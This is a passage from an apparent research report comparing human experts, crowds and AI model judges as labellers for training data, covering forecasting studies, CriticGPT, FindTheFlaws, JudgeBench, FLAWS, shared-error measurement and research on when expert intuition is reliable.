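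Early results from open questions can also mislead. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a late-2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so that forecast was too low. Because the best score can only go up, a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong before the deadline, but one that is too high can't. A tally taken before the deadline therefore favours whoever predicted the fastest progress.

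### Luck, delay and other people's choices

A good judgment can turn out badly. If an expert gives a treatment an 80% chance of success, it should fail one time in five, so a single failure doesn't show that the expert was wrong. Evaluators can address this by scoring many forecasts and giving every rater the same questions, so that a surprising event lowers the scores of all the raters who expected something else.

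The number of events needed to tell two forecasters apart can be very large. Suppose unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, and by the standard used earlier, a tester would need about 660 events to detect that difference reliably. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions, several of which depended on the same trend in AI. Its result is therefore stronger evidence against a large gap between experts and superforecasters than against a small one.

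Some evidence suggests that good forecasters aren't just lucky. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters remained accurate across several years of geopolitical questions. If their accuracy in the first year had been luck, most would have fallen back to the average in the next.

Superforecasters qualified by forecasting accurately and the experts by knowing a subject, so a tie between them doesn't show that ordinary informed amateurs are as good as experts. Tetlock's dilettantes are better evidence for that, because he didn't choose them for their accuracy.

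Outcomes often depend on people other than the forecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasive abilities from medium to high. OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework during the year, so the question had no answer. Forecasters also predicted the best score on a set of machine-learning problems. The official result used one model's score on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better if anyone had tested them. A good resolution rule covers such cases in advance, though nobody can foresee them all.

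Developers need labels to train a model now and can't wait years to find out whether a rater was any good. Wen and colleagues avoided the wait by using finished experiments whose results the raters hadn't seen. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly takes its pairs from public leaderboards, which could supply far more items than any panel of experts could judge. With finished experiments, however, results may leak to raters, and the published record leaves out many failures.

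### Longer forecasts

People without much seniority can do well on questions about the next year. The AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people for the survey that Epoch AI analysed. They were mostly junior, and most came through the AI Digest's monthly newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, and they expected three AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had no separate group of senior experts, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

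The three groups in the 2026 survey gave almost the same forecasts for the end of that year, but their median dates for an 8-hour time horizon were up to nine years apart. Groups that make the same forecasts are equally accurate, so questions that resolve soon may produce a tie simply because everyone extends the same trend. Questions about later dates leave more room for experts to be more or less accurate than others, but take longer to resolve.

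There is hardly any evidence about who forecasts more accurately over decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The tournament's accurate short-term forecasters held no consistent view of long-term risks, so their short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term view to trust.

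Comparing different studies won't isolate the effect of how far ahead people forecast, because the people and questions differ too. A better test would ask the same experts and amateurs to forecast the same quantity for several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for the total capacity of the world's largest data centres, with dates in 2026, 2027 and 2030.

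## Human experts and model judges on the same items

A developer can have a model judge choose the better answer instead of paying experts to do it. To find out whose labels are more accurate, a tester can give both the same items with known answers. However, the result is easy to misread if one side had better information, had already seen the answers or wrote the answer key.

### What a fair comparison needs

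Experts and models should receive the same items, background information and tools. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians evaluated GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions. For the last 170 questions, they were told that the model was right only 20% of the time. One clinician worked through the whole set and matched the answer key on 46% of the questions before this hint and 58% after it. The other clinicians, as a group, did not improve. If experts get a hint like this, the models should get it too.

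Giving human experts and model judges equal time makes less sense, because a model can read a long answer in seconds. But a model's accuracy also depends on how long it is allowed to reason. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini was right on 71% of JudgeBench pairs at its lowest reasoning setting and 81% at its highest. A practical solution is to give each side the time or money a developer would spend on a real label.

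A fair comparison of human experts and models needs an answer key that neither side wrote. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine, using labels that experts had agreed on as the key. The best of the four models without extended reasoning averaged about 69%, and the two reasoning models were not clearly better in most comparisons. Tseng and colleagues conclude that there is a notable gap between models and experts. But they didn't test any experts, and although the ones who wrote the key would score 100% by definition, a new expert might also score about 69%.

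The items should also be absent from the models' training data. Tan and colleagues report that the best reward models scored up to 97% on the mathematics and programming sets in an older benchmark, RewardBench, but only 64% on JudgeBench. They suspect that developers trained the reward models on data that overlapped with the older sets. JudgeBench is also harder, so overlap doesn't explain the whole gap.

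### Inserted bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared models with the contractors who supplied OpenAI's training data. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. Other contractors then reviewed the programs, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. Raters who didn't know who had written a review judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug.

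Both models caught substantially more bugs than the contractors. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up in reference manuals. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked the domain knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

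The choice of bugs should have made the test harder for the models. The contractors who inserted the bugs could try them on a model critic, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to use bugs that it missed at least one time in three. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained mostly on bugs inserted in the same way, but ChatGPT still beat the contractors without such training.

A more serious problem is that the main result is a detection rate without a matching false alarm rate. The more problems a review lists, the more likely it is to include the inserted bug, and the models' reviews were also much more likely to contain trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist. Like the journal reviewers in the BMJ trials, some contractors may have stopped writing after they found one serious fault. The result shows that the models' reviews mentioned more of the inserted bugs, but not how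 much better the models were at telling flawed code from sound code.

McAleese and colleagues think some programmers could surely beat these models, but they consider the contractors typical of the people who labelled data for ChatGPT. The study is therefore very relevant to a developer who hires from a similar pool, but it is much weaker evidence about a specialist reviewing code that uses a library they know well.

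A second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had already caught. This should have favoured the human reviewers, since it left out any bug the first contractor had missed. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. When contractors edited CriticGPT's draft, raters preferred the result to an unaided review in 60% of comparisons. The edited reviews also contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own.

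CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without its help, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. The 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT objected to, so these figures don't mean that it found four times as many errors. The results show that many answers rated "flawless" had faults that the first contractor missed.

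### Five sets of annotated flaws

FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, contains sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. The flawed solutions come with notes on what is wrong, so researchers can test whether a rater who rejects a solution has found the actual error.

| Share correct | Human experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
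|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer: sound or flawed? | 57.7% | 84.2% | 83.3% | 62.0% |
| Medical answer: what is the flaw? | 34.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 30.2% |
| Program: does it work? | 98.4% | 97.2% | 86.9% | 70.5% |
| Argument about a program: right verdict? | 92.2% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 70.9% |
| Argument about a program: what is the flaw? | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.6% | 44.7% |
| Right verdict but bad reasoning: what is the flaw? | 26.4% | 23.6% | 19.0% | 9.1% |

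The models date from late 2024 and early 2025. A language model graded each description of a flaw by comparing it with an expert's, so a correct description could lose credit for its wording or for naming a different real flaw.

The models were better than the clinician at telling sound medical answers from flawed ones, not just more likely to reject answers. The clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers and rejected 8% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 79% and rejected 5%, for a d′ of about 2.5.

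This is still only one clinician, and the exam questions had been public since 2021. Recchia and colleagues checked that the answers didn't appear on the first page of a Google search, which made the key harder for the clinicians to look up, but a model could still have learned it in training. The clinicians also trained mostly in the UK, while the key assumed US practice. These differences could explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

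The experts did much better on programming, where they matched o3-mini and clearly beat the other models. One reason may be that the instructions made them check their work. Annotators had to supply an input on which a program failed to call it wrong, or four test cases that it passed to call it right. The models seem to have had only the text to work from. OpenAI's contractors could also run code, but they were writing open-ended reviews and didn't have to prove a bug with a failing test. The instructions may therefore matter as much as the raters' skill.

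Experts had their clearest lead in Lojban. An expert judged 92% of sentences correctly and identified 87% of the errors, and every model did well below this on both tasks. Lojban has few speakers, so there is little text for models to learn from. However, experts also wrote the answer key, and the Lojban community disagrees about some of the rules, which led one of the two reviewers to object to 18 of the 48 questions. Experts also wrote the keys in surgery and law, but there the best models were about as good as the experts at telling sound sentences from flawed ones.

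FindTheFlaws also reports "expert baselines" of 93% and 74% for its mathematics and science sets, but a model, not people, produced these figures. It located the first error while seeing the correct and flawed solutions side by side, so the figures can't show whether experts beat models on those sets.

### Hard tests without an expert group

Tan and colleagues' 2024 JudgeBench paper reported that GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, did no better than random guessing. It judged 51% of pairs correctly with a simple prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one. But the benchmark showed each pair in both orders, and random guessing scores only 25% under that rule. GPT-4o could therefore have had some real skill and lost points by changing its answer when the order changed.

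JudgeBench's near-chance result for model judges was soon out of date. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 75%, and o3-mini reached 81% in early 2025. Several generations of models have followed, so the original result is not evidence that model judges are near chance today. These scores also don't show whether models are better than experts, because they cover only models.

The same gap limits *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a newer test with 713 errors planted in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper, a model listed the main claims and then rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model then searched for the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded any error it found. Only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 generated passed this and the other checks. Graduate-level researchers examined 118 of the planted errors and judged 90% of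 Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 97% of GPT-5's to be genuine scientific errors.

Xi and colleagues also tried to avoid papers in the models' training data by using only those that first appeared online after January 2025. Most of the five models they tested had stated knowledge cutoffs before then, though developers may have used newer text in later training.

GPT-5 did best. Its top guess was right for 9% of the papers, and one of its first ten guesses was right for 39%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% of major errors that the BMJ reviewers found, because those reviewers had different papers and different errors, and nobody had removed the easy ones. GPT-5 also usually offered nine guesses per paper, and a human reviewer who reported nine serious errors in every paper would find more real ones too. Xi and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on the original papers.

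These scores come from 2025, and newer models may score higher. To compare models with experts, a tester could give human reviewers the same 713 papers, allow the models and reviewers the same number of guesses, and include unaltered papers.

### Solving a question and judging an answer

Someone solving a problem can choose the method they know best, while someone judging a solution has to follow another person's method and notice where it goes wrong. Judging can be easier than solving because the work is already on the page, or harder because the error is hidden in a convincing argument.

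Tan and colleagues had models solve the questions behind JudgeBench, and compared the results with their accuracy as judges:

| | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

All three models were better at judging mathematics than solving it, and worse at judging programs than writing them. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a judge chooses between only two answers and is much more likely to guess right. That makes the programming result more striking. Claude solved 37 of the 42 programming problems but picked the correct program in only 27 of the pairs.

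When a question has one short answer, a judge can solve it and choose the answer that matches. The judge's accuracy then depends mostly on how well it solves such questions. This method doesn't work for a legal strategy or a treatment plan, where two good answers can differ. It also misses bad reasoning that leads to the right conclusion. In FindTheFlaws, both experts and models identified the flaw in at most about a quarter of such cases.

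A model judge may correctly reject a solution without identifying the error in it. On flawed solutions to GPQA questions, GPT-4o gave the correct verdict 75% of the time but named the right error only 41% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher on both measures, at 96% and 62%, but it also rejected 45% of the sound worked solutions, which experts had checked. A model that is very good at answering science questions could therefore be a poor judge of other people's reasoning.

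In an experiment that closely resembles preference labelling, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of programs for difficult contest problems. One program in each pair passed all the tests, and the contractors had 20 minutes to identify it without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and showing them a model's critique of each program made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many attempts to get a working program but only one critique per program, which they suspect wasn't enough to find the bugs. The contractors' difficulty suggests that reading programs under time pressure is a weak way to label them when they could be run against tests instead.

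### Measuring shared errors

Model judges and the models they judge often learn from similar text through similar training. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the OpenAI study started from the same partly trained model. If the answering model has learned a false claim, the judge may have learned it too, and will then prefer the answer that repeats it.

Human-inserted bugs are a poor test of a model judge because the judge could catch all of them and still miss the errors that models make on their own.

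To look for shared errors, the tester gives the answering model and the judge the same closed questions separately. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, and j the share of questions that both get wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated:

expected share of joint mistakes = e₁ × e₂

Shared errors push j above this figure. Suppose the answering model is wrong on 20% of questions:

| | Wrong overall | Expected joint mistakes | Actual joint mistakes | Wrong where the answering model is wrong |
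|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 10% | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| Expert | 15% | 3% | 3% | 15% |

The judge is more accurate than the expert overall, at 90% against 85%. But on the questions that the answering model gets wrong, the expert is right 85% of the time and the judge only 70%. Those are the questions where a label can teach the model something, so the expert may still be the better rater.

The rate of joint mistakes can also be high because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two raters are each wrong on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Each is wrong on 20% of questions overall, so the formula predicts 4% joint mistakes, but the actual rate is 6.25%. A tester can reduce this problem by calculating the rates separately for easy and hard questions. Wrong answer keys also raise the rate, because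 two raters who both give the right answer are both marked wrong.

Two clinicians answered each of the 319 medical questions in Recchia and colleagues' study. According to the answer key, the first was wrong on 48% of questions and the second, who was one of nine doctors, on 46%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 22% of questions, but both were wrong on 30%, or 97 questions. The researchers excluded those 97 from the scores because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong.

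A test can also check whether two raters choose the same wrong answers. The first clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 201 questions, although GPT-4 was right on only 64, so at least 137 of the clinician's 153 mistakes matched the model's. Each question had five options. If the clinician had picked among the wrong ones at random, only about a quarter of the mistakes on questions GPT-4 missed would have matched. But the clinicians could read GPT-4's explanation before answering, so the model may have persuaded them. To measure independent errors, a tester has to collect the human answers before showing the model's. Expert labels may likewise be less independent, and so less worth buying, if the experts can see a chatbot's advice as they label.

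For models, JudgeBench offers an indirect measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64% of pairs written by GPT-4o but only 45% of pairs it had written itself. Claude's pairs were slightly harder in general, since GPT-4o scored 57% on its own pairs and 54% on Claude's, but that explains only a small part of Claude's 19-point drop. Tan and colleagues also built each set from questions that the writing model sometimes got wrong, so Claude's pairs concentrated on its own weak points. The drop shows that a model can be a bad judge of its own mistakes, but not how often two different models make the same ones.

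The FLAWS results are less clear. All five models found fewer of the errors planted by GPT-5 than of those planted by Gemini. GPT-5 itself fell from 44% on Gemini's errors to 31% on its own, but DeepSeek's model also fell, from 39% to 28%. GPT-5's errors were therefore harder for every model, perhaps because its filter had removed more of the easy ones, and its lower score on them isn't clear evidence of a blind spot. GPT-5 also found nearly a third of the errors that a fresh copy of itself had missed during filtering. Some of this was due to more lenient scoring, but a single miss evidently doesn't prove a permanent blind spot. Running each model several times would show which questions it gets wrong consistently.

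Having several models discuss an answer doesn't necessarily remove shared errors. Tseng and colleagues let three models read one another's reasoning and revise their labels for up to two rounds. Accuracy improved and the models ended in nearly perfect agreement, but they sometimes settled on a wrong label even when one of them had started with the right one. Tseng and colleagues assumed that discussion couldn't correct the label if all three started out wrong.

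### How much a model's lead is worth

Experts are often no longer the best reference for closed questions with a reliable key. On GPQA's Diamond subset, LabIndex lists scores of 93% to 94% for the best models, far above the experts' 70%. Those scores may be close to the highest that the key allows. Recchia and colleagues had new experts work through the 198 Diamond questions, and marked seven as unreliable because of disagreements with the original authors. If the key is wrong on all seven, a perfect test-taker would score about 96%. When models score this close to the maximum, an expert who disagrees with the best model on a similar question is probably mistaken, and a developer would need a good reason to train on the expert's label.

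But these are also the questions on which developers can most easily train models, because a program can check the answers, so a high score may reflect practice on that kind of question. In a small example from the OpenAI study, CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Without an added search procedure that lengthened its reviews, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally. The Lojban result also fits this explanation, but it covers only one unusual subject.

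A specially trained model was also right more often than the experts in the earlier test of predicting research results, so the models' lead extends beyond exam questions. But its developers could train it on similar pairs only because the experiments in those pairs had known results.

An expert who is less accurate than a model judge can still improve the labels if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the judge mislabels 10% of pairs, the expert mislabels 15%, and 3% are mislabeled by both. They disagree on 19% of pairs. If someone can settle those disagreements correctly, by running the code or finding the original measurement, the error rate falls from the judge's 10% to 3%. If the expert had shared all of the judge's mistakes, settling every disagreement would leave the error rate at 10%.

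## Why expertise pays in some tasks and not in others

Experts clearly beat skilled non-experts on GPQA, but they only matched well-read amateurs on political forecasts and did no better than chance at predicting which research method would perform better. Psychologists had an explanation for this kind of pattern long before experts were paid to rate chatbots.

### Two conditions for skilled judgment

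In 2009, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition failed, and Klein for studies of firefighters who used it well. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation matches past cases in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only under two conditions:

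- The task has valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
- The expert has been able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses who care for very sick newborns seem to meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews uncovered the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Share traders don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so a trader has nothing to learn from practice.

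Valid cues don't have to give certainty. A skilled poker player loses many hands but still makes better bets than a beginner. Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands between them, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

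Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different tasks. Decision researchers mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, where the expert judges human behaviour, while cognitive scientists looked at static fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein list the occupations in his review, including these:

| Experienced people did well | Experienced people did poorly | Depended on the task |
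|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Experts who do poorly may still do better than laypeople. Kahneman and Klein point out that some researchers compare professionals with their best colleagues while others compare them with a statistical formula, and that an experienced clinician can do better than a novice but worse than the formula. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate than clinicians in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. These counts don't measure the clinicians' advantage over other people.

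Formulas outperform experts largely because they are consistent. In a 1970 experiment by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The model contained no extra medical knowledge, so the improvement must have come from applying the clinician's rules the same way every time. A reward model trained on an expert's labels might be more accurate than the expert for the same reason, but it would also keep any mistaken rule that the expert applied consistently.

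### What the conditions predict for raters

The two conditions apply to judgments a rater makes by recognition, such as whether a diagnosis fits a patient or whether an argument would persuade a court. They don't apply to plain facts, since a pharmacist can learn a maximum dose from a reference book without ever seeing an overdose.

Raters also rarely find out whether their labels were right, because the developer usually doesn't know either. Any skill they have must therefore come from their ordinary work, and it should be greatest for the kinds of judgments they get feedback on there.

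Programmers get much of that feedback immediately, as when code crashes within seconds, so they should be good at judging whether ordinary code works. A security flaw may stay hidden for years, and most programmers never hear about the ones they introduced. Their advantage over skilled non-experts should therefore be smaller when judging security, at least when that advantage depends on intuition.

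Doctors get better feedback on some tasks than on others. An emergency doctor often learns within hours whether chest pain was a heart attack, while a family doctor who recommends a diet may never learn whether it prevented one. Psychiatrists are on the list of occupations that did poorly, which fits the low agreement among psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. Their different values may also explain that disagreement.

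Lawyers get some of the slowest feedback. A court may rule years after the advice was given, and most contracts never lead to a lawsuit. Lawyers should clearly outperform laypeople at working out what a statute requires, because their training supplies rules and definitions, but their advantage should be smaller at predicting how a judge will decide.

A chemist soon sees whether a reaction worked, but a scientist who reviews research proposals rarely sees anyone carry out the rejected ones. This difference in feedback would explain why experts can do well on GPQA but badly at picking the winning research method.

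Professionals can therefore be skilled at one task in their field and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the normal case. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Whether doctors or lawyers make good raters likewise depends on the task.

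Predictions are easy to fit to known results. A better check is to apply them to a field where the truth is certain and researchers have tested experts and novices on the same items.

### Fingerprint examiners and novices

Fingerprint matching suits this purpose because researchers can use prints whose source they know. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) tested 44 professional examiners and 44 novices similar to them in age, gender and education. Each person judged 24 pairs of prints, about half of them from the same finger. The prints came from real case files, and the researchers chose pairs that were very hard to tell apart. Each examiner saw the same pairs as one novice. Both groups worked under time limits and without an examiner's usual tools.

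| Share correct | Examiners | Novices | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 82.7% | 58.8% | 24 points |
| Prints from the same finger | 76.9% | 70.3% | 7 points |
| Prints from different fingers | 88.2% | 47.9% | 40 points |

The examiners' overall advantage is large, but most of it comes from similar prints that don't match. The examiners would have been 7 points ahead on a test with only matching prints and 40 points ahead on one with only non-matching prints.

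Caution explains part of the difference between the two kinds of pair, since the novices answered "same finger" 61% of the time and the examiners 44%. But the examiners were also much better at telling the prints apart. Calculated from the pooled results, d′, which measures this ability separately from caution, was about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices. If the novices had wrongly declared a match as rarely as the examiners did, they would have recognised only about 24% of the true matches, compared with the examiners' 77%.

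*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports a similar gap, with examiners right on 93% of pairs and novices on 69%. The examiners never declared a false match, while the novices declared one on 24.6% of the non-matching pairs.

Small changes to the task can shrink or remove the experts' advantage. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, participants saw one print, then a blank screen for five seconds, then a second print. Examiners and novices did equally well on matching prints, but examiners were far better on similar prints from different fingers. In *Beyond minutiae*, where participants matched fragments of prints, examiners scored 35.8% and novices 30.5%, a lead of 5.3 points with a plausible range of 1.5 to 9.2.

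The advantage disappeared in a memory test described in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014). Participants studied a set of prints and tried to recognise them a few minutes later, and both groups performed at about chance. Examiners compare prints side by side in their daily work and have no reason to practise remembering them.

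This fits the first condition well, because the ridges on a finger are reliable cues. It fits the second less well, because examiners seldom discover that they were wrong. As Robson and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows for certain who left the print in a real case. Examiners may learn from easy pairs where the answer is obvious, or from practice prints with a known source. Whatever the explanation, people who see enough examples can evidently become skilled without reliable feedback on every decision.

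They don't become skilled quickly, though. Thompson and colleagues report that new trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matches from similar non-matches. They were only more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience did about as well as qualified examiners. A short training course for raters could likewise make them object to more answers without making them better at finding the bad ones.

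### Crowds and experts labelling text

Fingerprint studies usually compare one examiner with one novice, but a developer can also pool the labels of many cheap workers. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) compared pooled labels with those of experts in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*.

In the medical task, people read 975 sentences from research abstracts, each with two highlighted terms, and decided how the terms were related. One sentence describes an antibiotic that failed to cure a pregnant woman's syphilis. Fifteen online workers labelled each sentence for five cents apiece. Medical students served as the experts, with one student labelling each sentence. In a second task, workers marked the words that referred to events in 200 news sentences. The experts were linguists who had agreed on a joint answer.

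For their main result, Dumitrache and colleagues scored each possible label and accepted every label whose score passed a cutoff. The score is the number of workers who chose the label, divided by the square root of the sum of all the labels' squared counts. If 8 workers choose "prevents" and 7 choose "treats", the score for "treats" is 7 / √(8² + 7²) = 0.66. That passes the medical task's cutoff of 0.6, so the method accepts both labels, while an ordinary majority vote would accept only "prevents".

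| Accuracy | Medical relations | News events |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled crowd | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| Experts | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Majority vote of the crowd | 90.2% | 49.2% |
| One crowd worker | 74.8% | 50.1% |

The pooled crowd and the experts did not differ significantly on either task, but a single medical student was 18 points more accurate than a single crowd worker. (The study also reports that only 22% of the relations marked by a single worker were correct. That is impossible given the other figures, so the accuracy figure is probably more reliable.) Pooling can therefore make up for a lack of training, even though training makes a difference for individuals.

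Dumitrache and colleagues also estimated that expert labels cost three times as much as pooled crowd labels of equal quality. The crowd's score on the medical task levelled off at about eight workers.

The answer key is the study's main weakness. The researchers accepted a label as correct when the crowd and the experts agreed on it, and one of the study's authors decided who was right when they disagreed. The expert advantage depends only on the disagreements, so one person's judgment determined the result.

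The accuracies give a rough idea of how much the result depended on the author who settled disputes between the crowd and the experts. If every label the two groups agreed on counted as correct, their error rates on the medical task, 6.8% for the crowd and 7.3% for the experts, add up to the share of labels in dispute, about 14%. The author must then have sided with the crowd in about 52% of disputes. Siding with the experts in 60% would have put the experts almost 3 points ahead. The researchers also chose the cutoff that gave the pooled crowd its best score on these same items, an advantage the experts didn't have.

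On a third task, describing sounds with keywords, the crowd did much better than the experts. But the experts were just the people who had uploaded the recordings, and they had supplied far fewer keywords than the ten workers who described each sound. After removing workers for poor quality, the researchers counted every remaining crowd keyword as correct, so a group that offered more keywords was almost bound to score higher.

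The tie on the medical task makes sense because the sentence usually states how the terms are related. Finding that relation takes only a little medical knowledge and careful reading, which most adults have practised for decades. The result would probably be different if the workers had to judge whether the sentence was true.

### How narrow expertise is

A cardiologist who rates an answer about a skin disease may perform more like a skilled non-expert than like a dermatologist. GPQA's non-experts were also highly trained, but in other sciences, and they did little better than guessing.

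How much a developer gains from hiring experts depends on which questions each expert receives. Suppose specialists have a 20-point advantage in their own subfield and a 3-point advantage elsewhere in their profession. If they receive questions from the whole profession and 30% fall in their subfield, their average advantage is about 8 points. Sending each question to the right specialist raises it to 20 points with the same people and the same number of labels.

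Asking experts to decline questions outside their competence could help, but may work better in some fields than others. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback, tend to refuse such questions. Finance professionals and psychotherapists may instead carry their confidence over from tasks they do well to tasks they don't. Experts can also be underconfident. The Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person* describes an experiment by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint examiners were more accurate than novices but rated their confidence lower, at 2.4 on a six-point scale against the novices' 3.1.

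That experiment is also evidence that expertise can extend to slightly different tasks. Examiners beat novices at matching prints to people rather than to single fingers, even though they don't do this in their work. But the new task used the same kind of image as their usual work, and probably many of the same cues. A cardiologist answering a question about a different organ has less relevant experience to draw on.

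Expertise may narrow what people notice. In one trial of a fingerprint study, researchers hid an image of a gorilla in a print. Fingerprint examiners were less likely than novices to see it, although they looked at the print for about twice as long. A specialist judging an answer might similarly concentrate on the part they know best and overlook an obvious fault elsewhere.

Some questions cross so many subfields that no single specialist can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose having specialists rule out answers instead. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be certain that it isn't heart disease.

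In their method, each option on a multiple-choice question belongs to a different specialty. The tester picks one option at random and asks the matching specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the tester records whether the model being tested avoided that option. Let K be the number of options and q the share of rejected options that the model avoided. Then:

estimated accuracy of the model = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

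With four options and a model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time, the model's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 70%. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any question. However, the estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels, because ruling out one option in four provides much less information than naming the correct one. At 70% accuracy, the tester needs nearly four times as many rejections as ordinary labels for the same precision.

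The formula also magnifies errors in q. With four options, an error of 2 points becomes 6 points in the estimate, so the specialists have to be very reliable about what they reject. The method also needs questions whose options divide neatly by specialty, so it suits a list of possible diagnoses better than a choice between two long treatment plans.

Preference pairs can take less expertise to label, because an expert may need to judge only one of the answers. If exactly one of the two answers is correct, ruling out one shows that the other is right. A cardiologist can then choose between a heart diagnosis and a lung diagnosis without knowing anything about lungs. If both answers might be wrong, rejecting the heart diagnosis doesn't show that the lung diagnosis is right, and the developer still needs a lung specialist.

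### Task features and the expert advantage

These features tend to occur together, and no study has varied all of them separately. For example, fields with reliable cues often have good feedback too, so it is hard to tell which one produces the skill. The table shows the advantage experts should have over skilled non-experts based on each feature, and whether direct comparisons support that prediction.

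| Task feature | Expert advantage if yes | Expert advantage if no |
|---|---|---|
| Do reliable cues point to the right answer? | Large, after years of practice (evidence: fingerprints, though against ordinary novices) | Little or none (evidence: political forecasts) |
| Does the expert's work give prompt, clear feedback? | Large (inference from the lists of occupations) | Small, with a risk of overconfidence (inference; fingerprint examiners are a partial exception) |
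| Can a non-expert easily look the answer up? | Small (inference) | Large (evidence: GPQA and the virology tests) |
| Is the question in the expert's own subfield? | Large (evidence: GPQA) | Little or none in another science (evidence: GPQA's non-experts); somewhere in between for another specialty in the same profession (inference) |

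## Credentials against qualification tests

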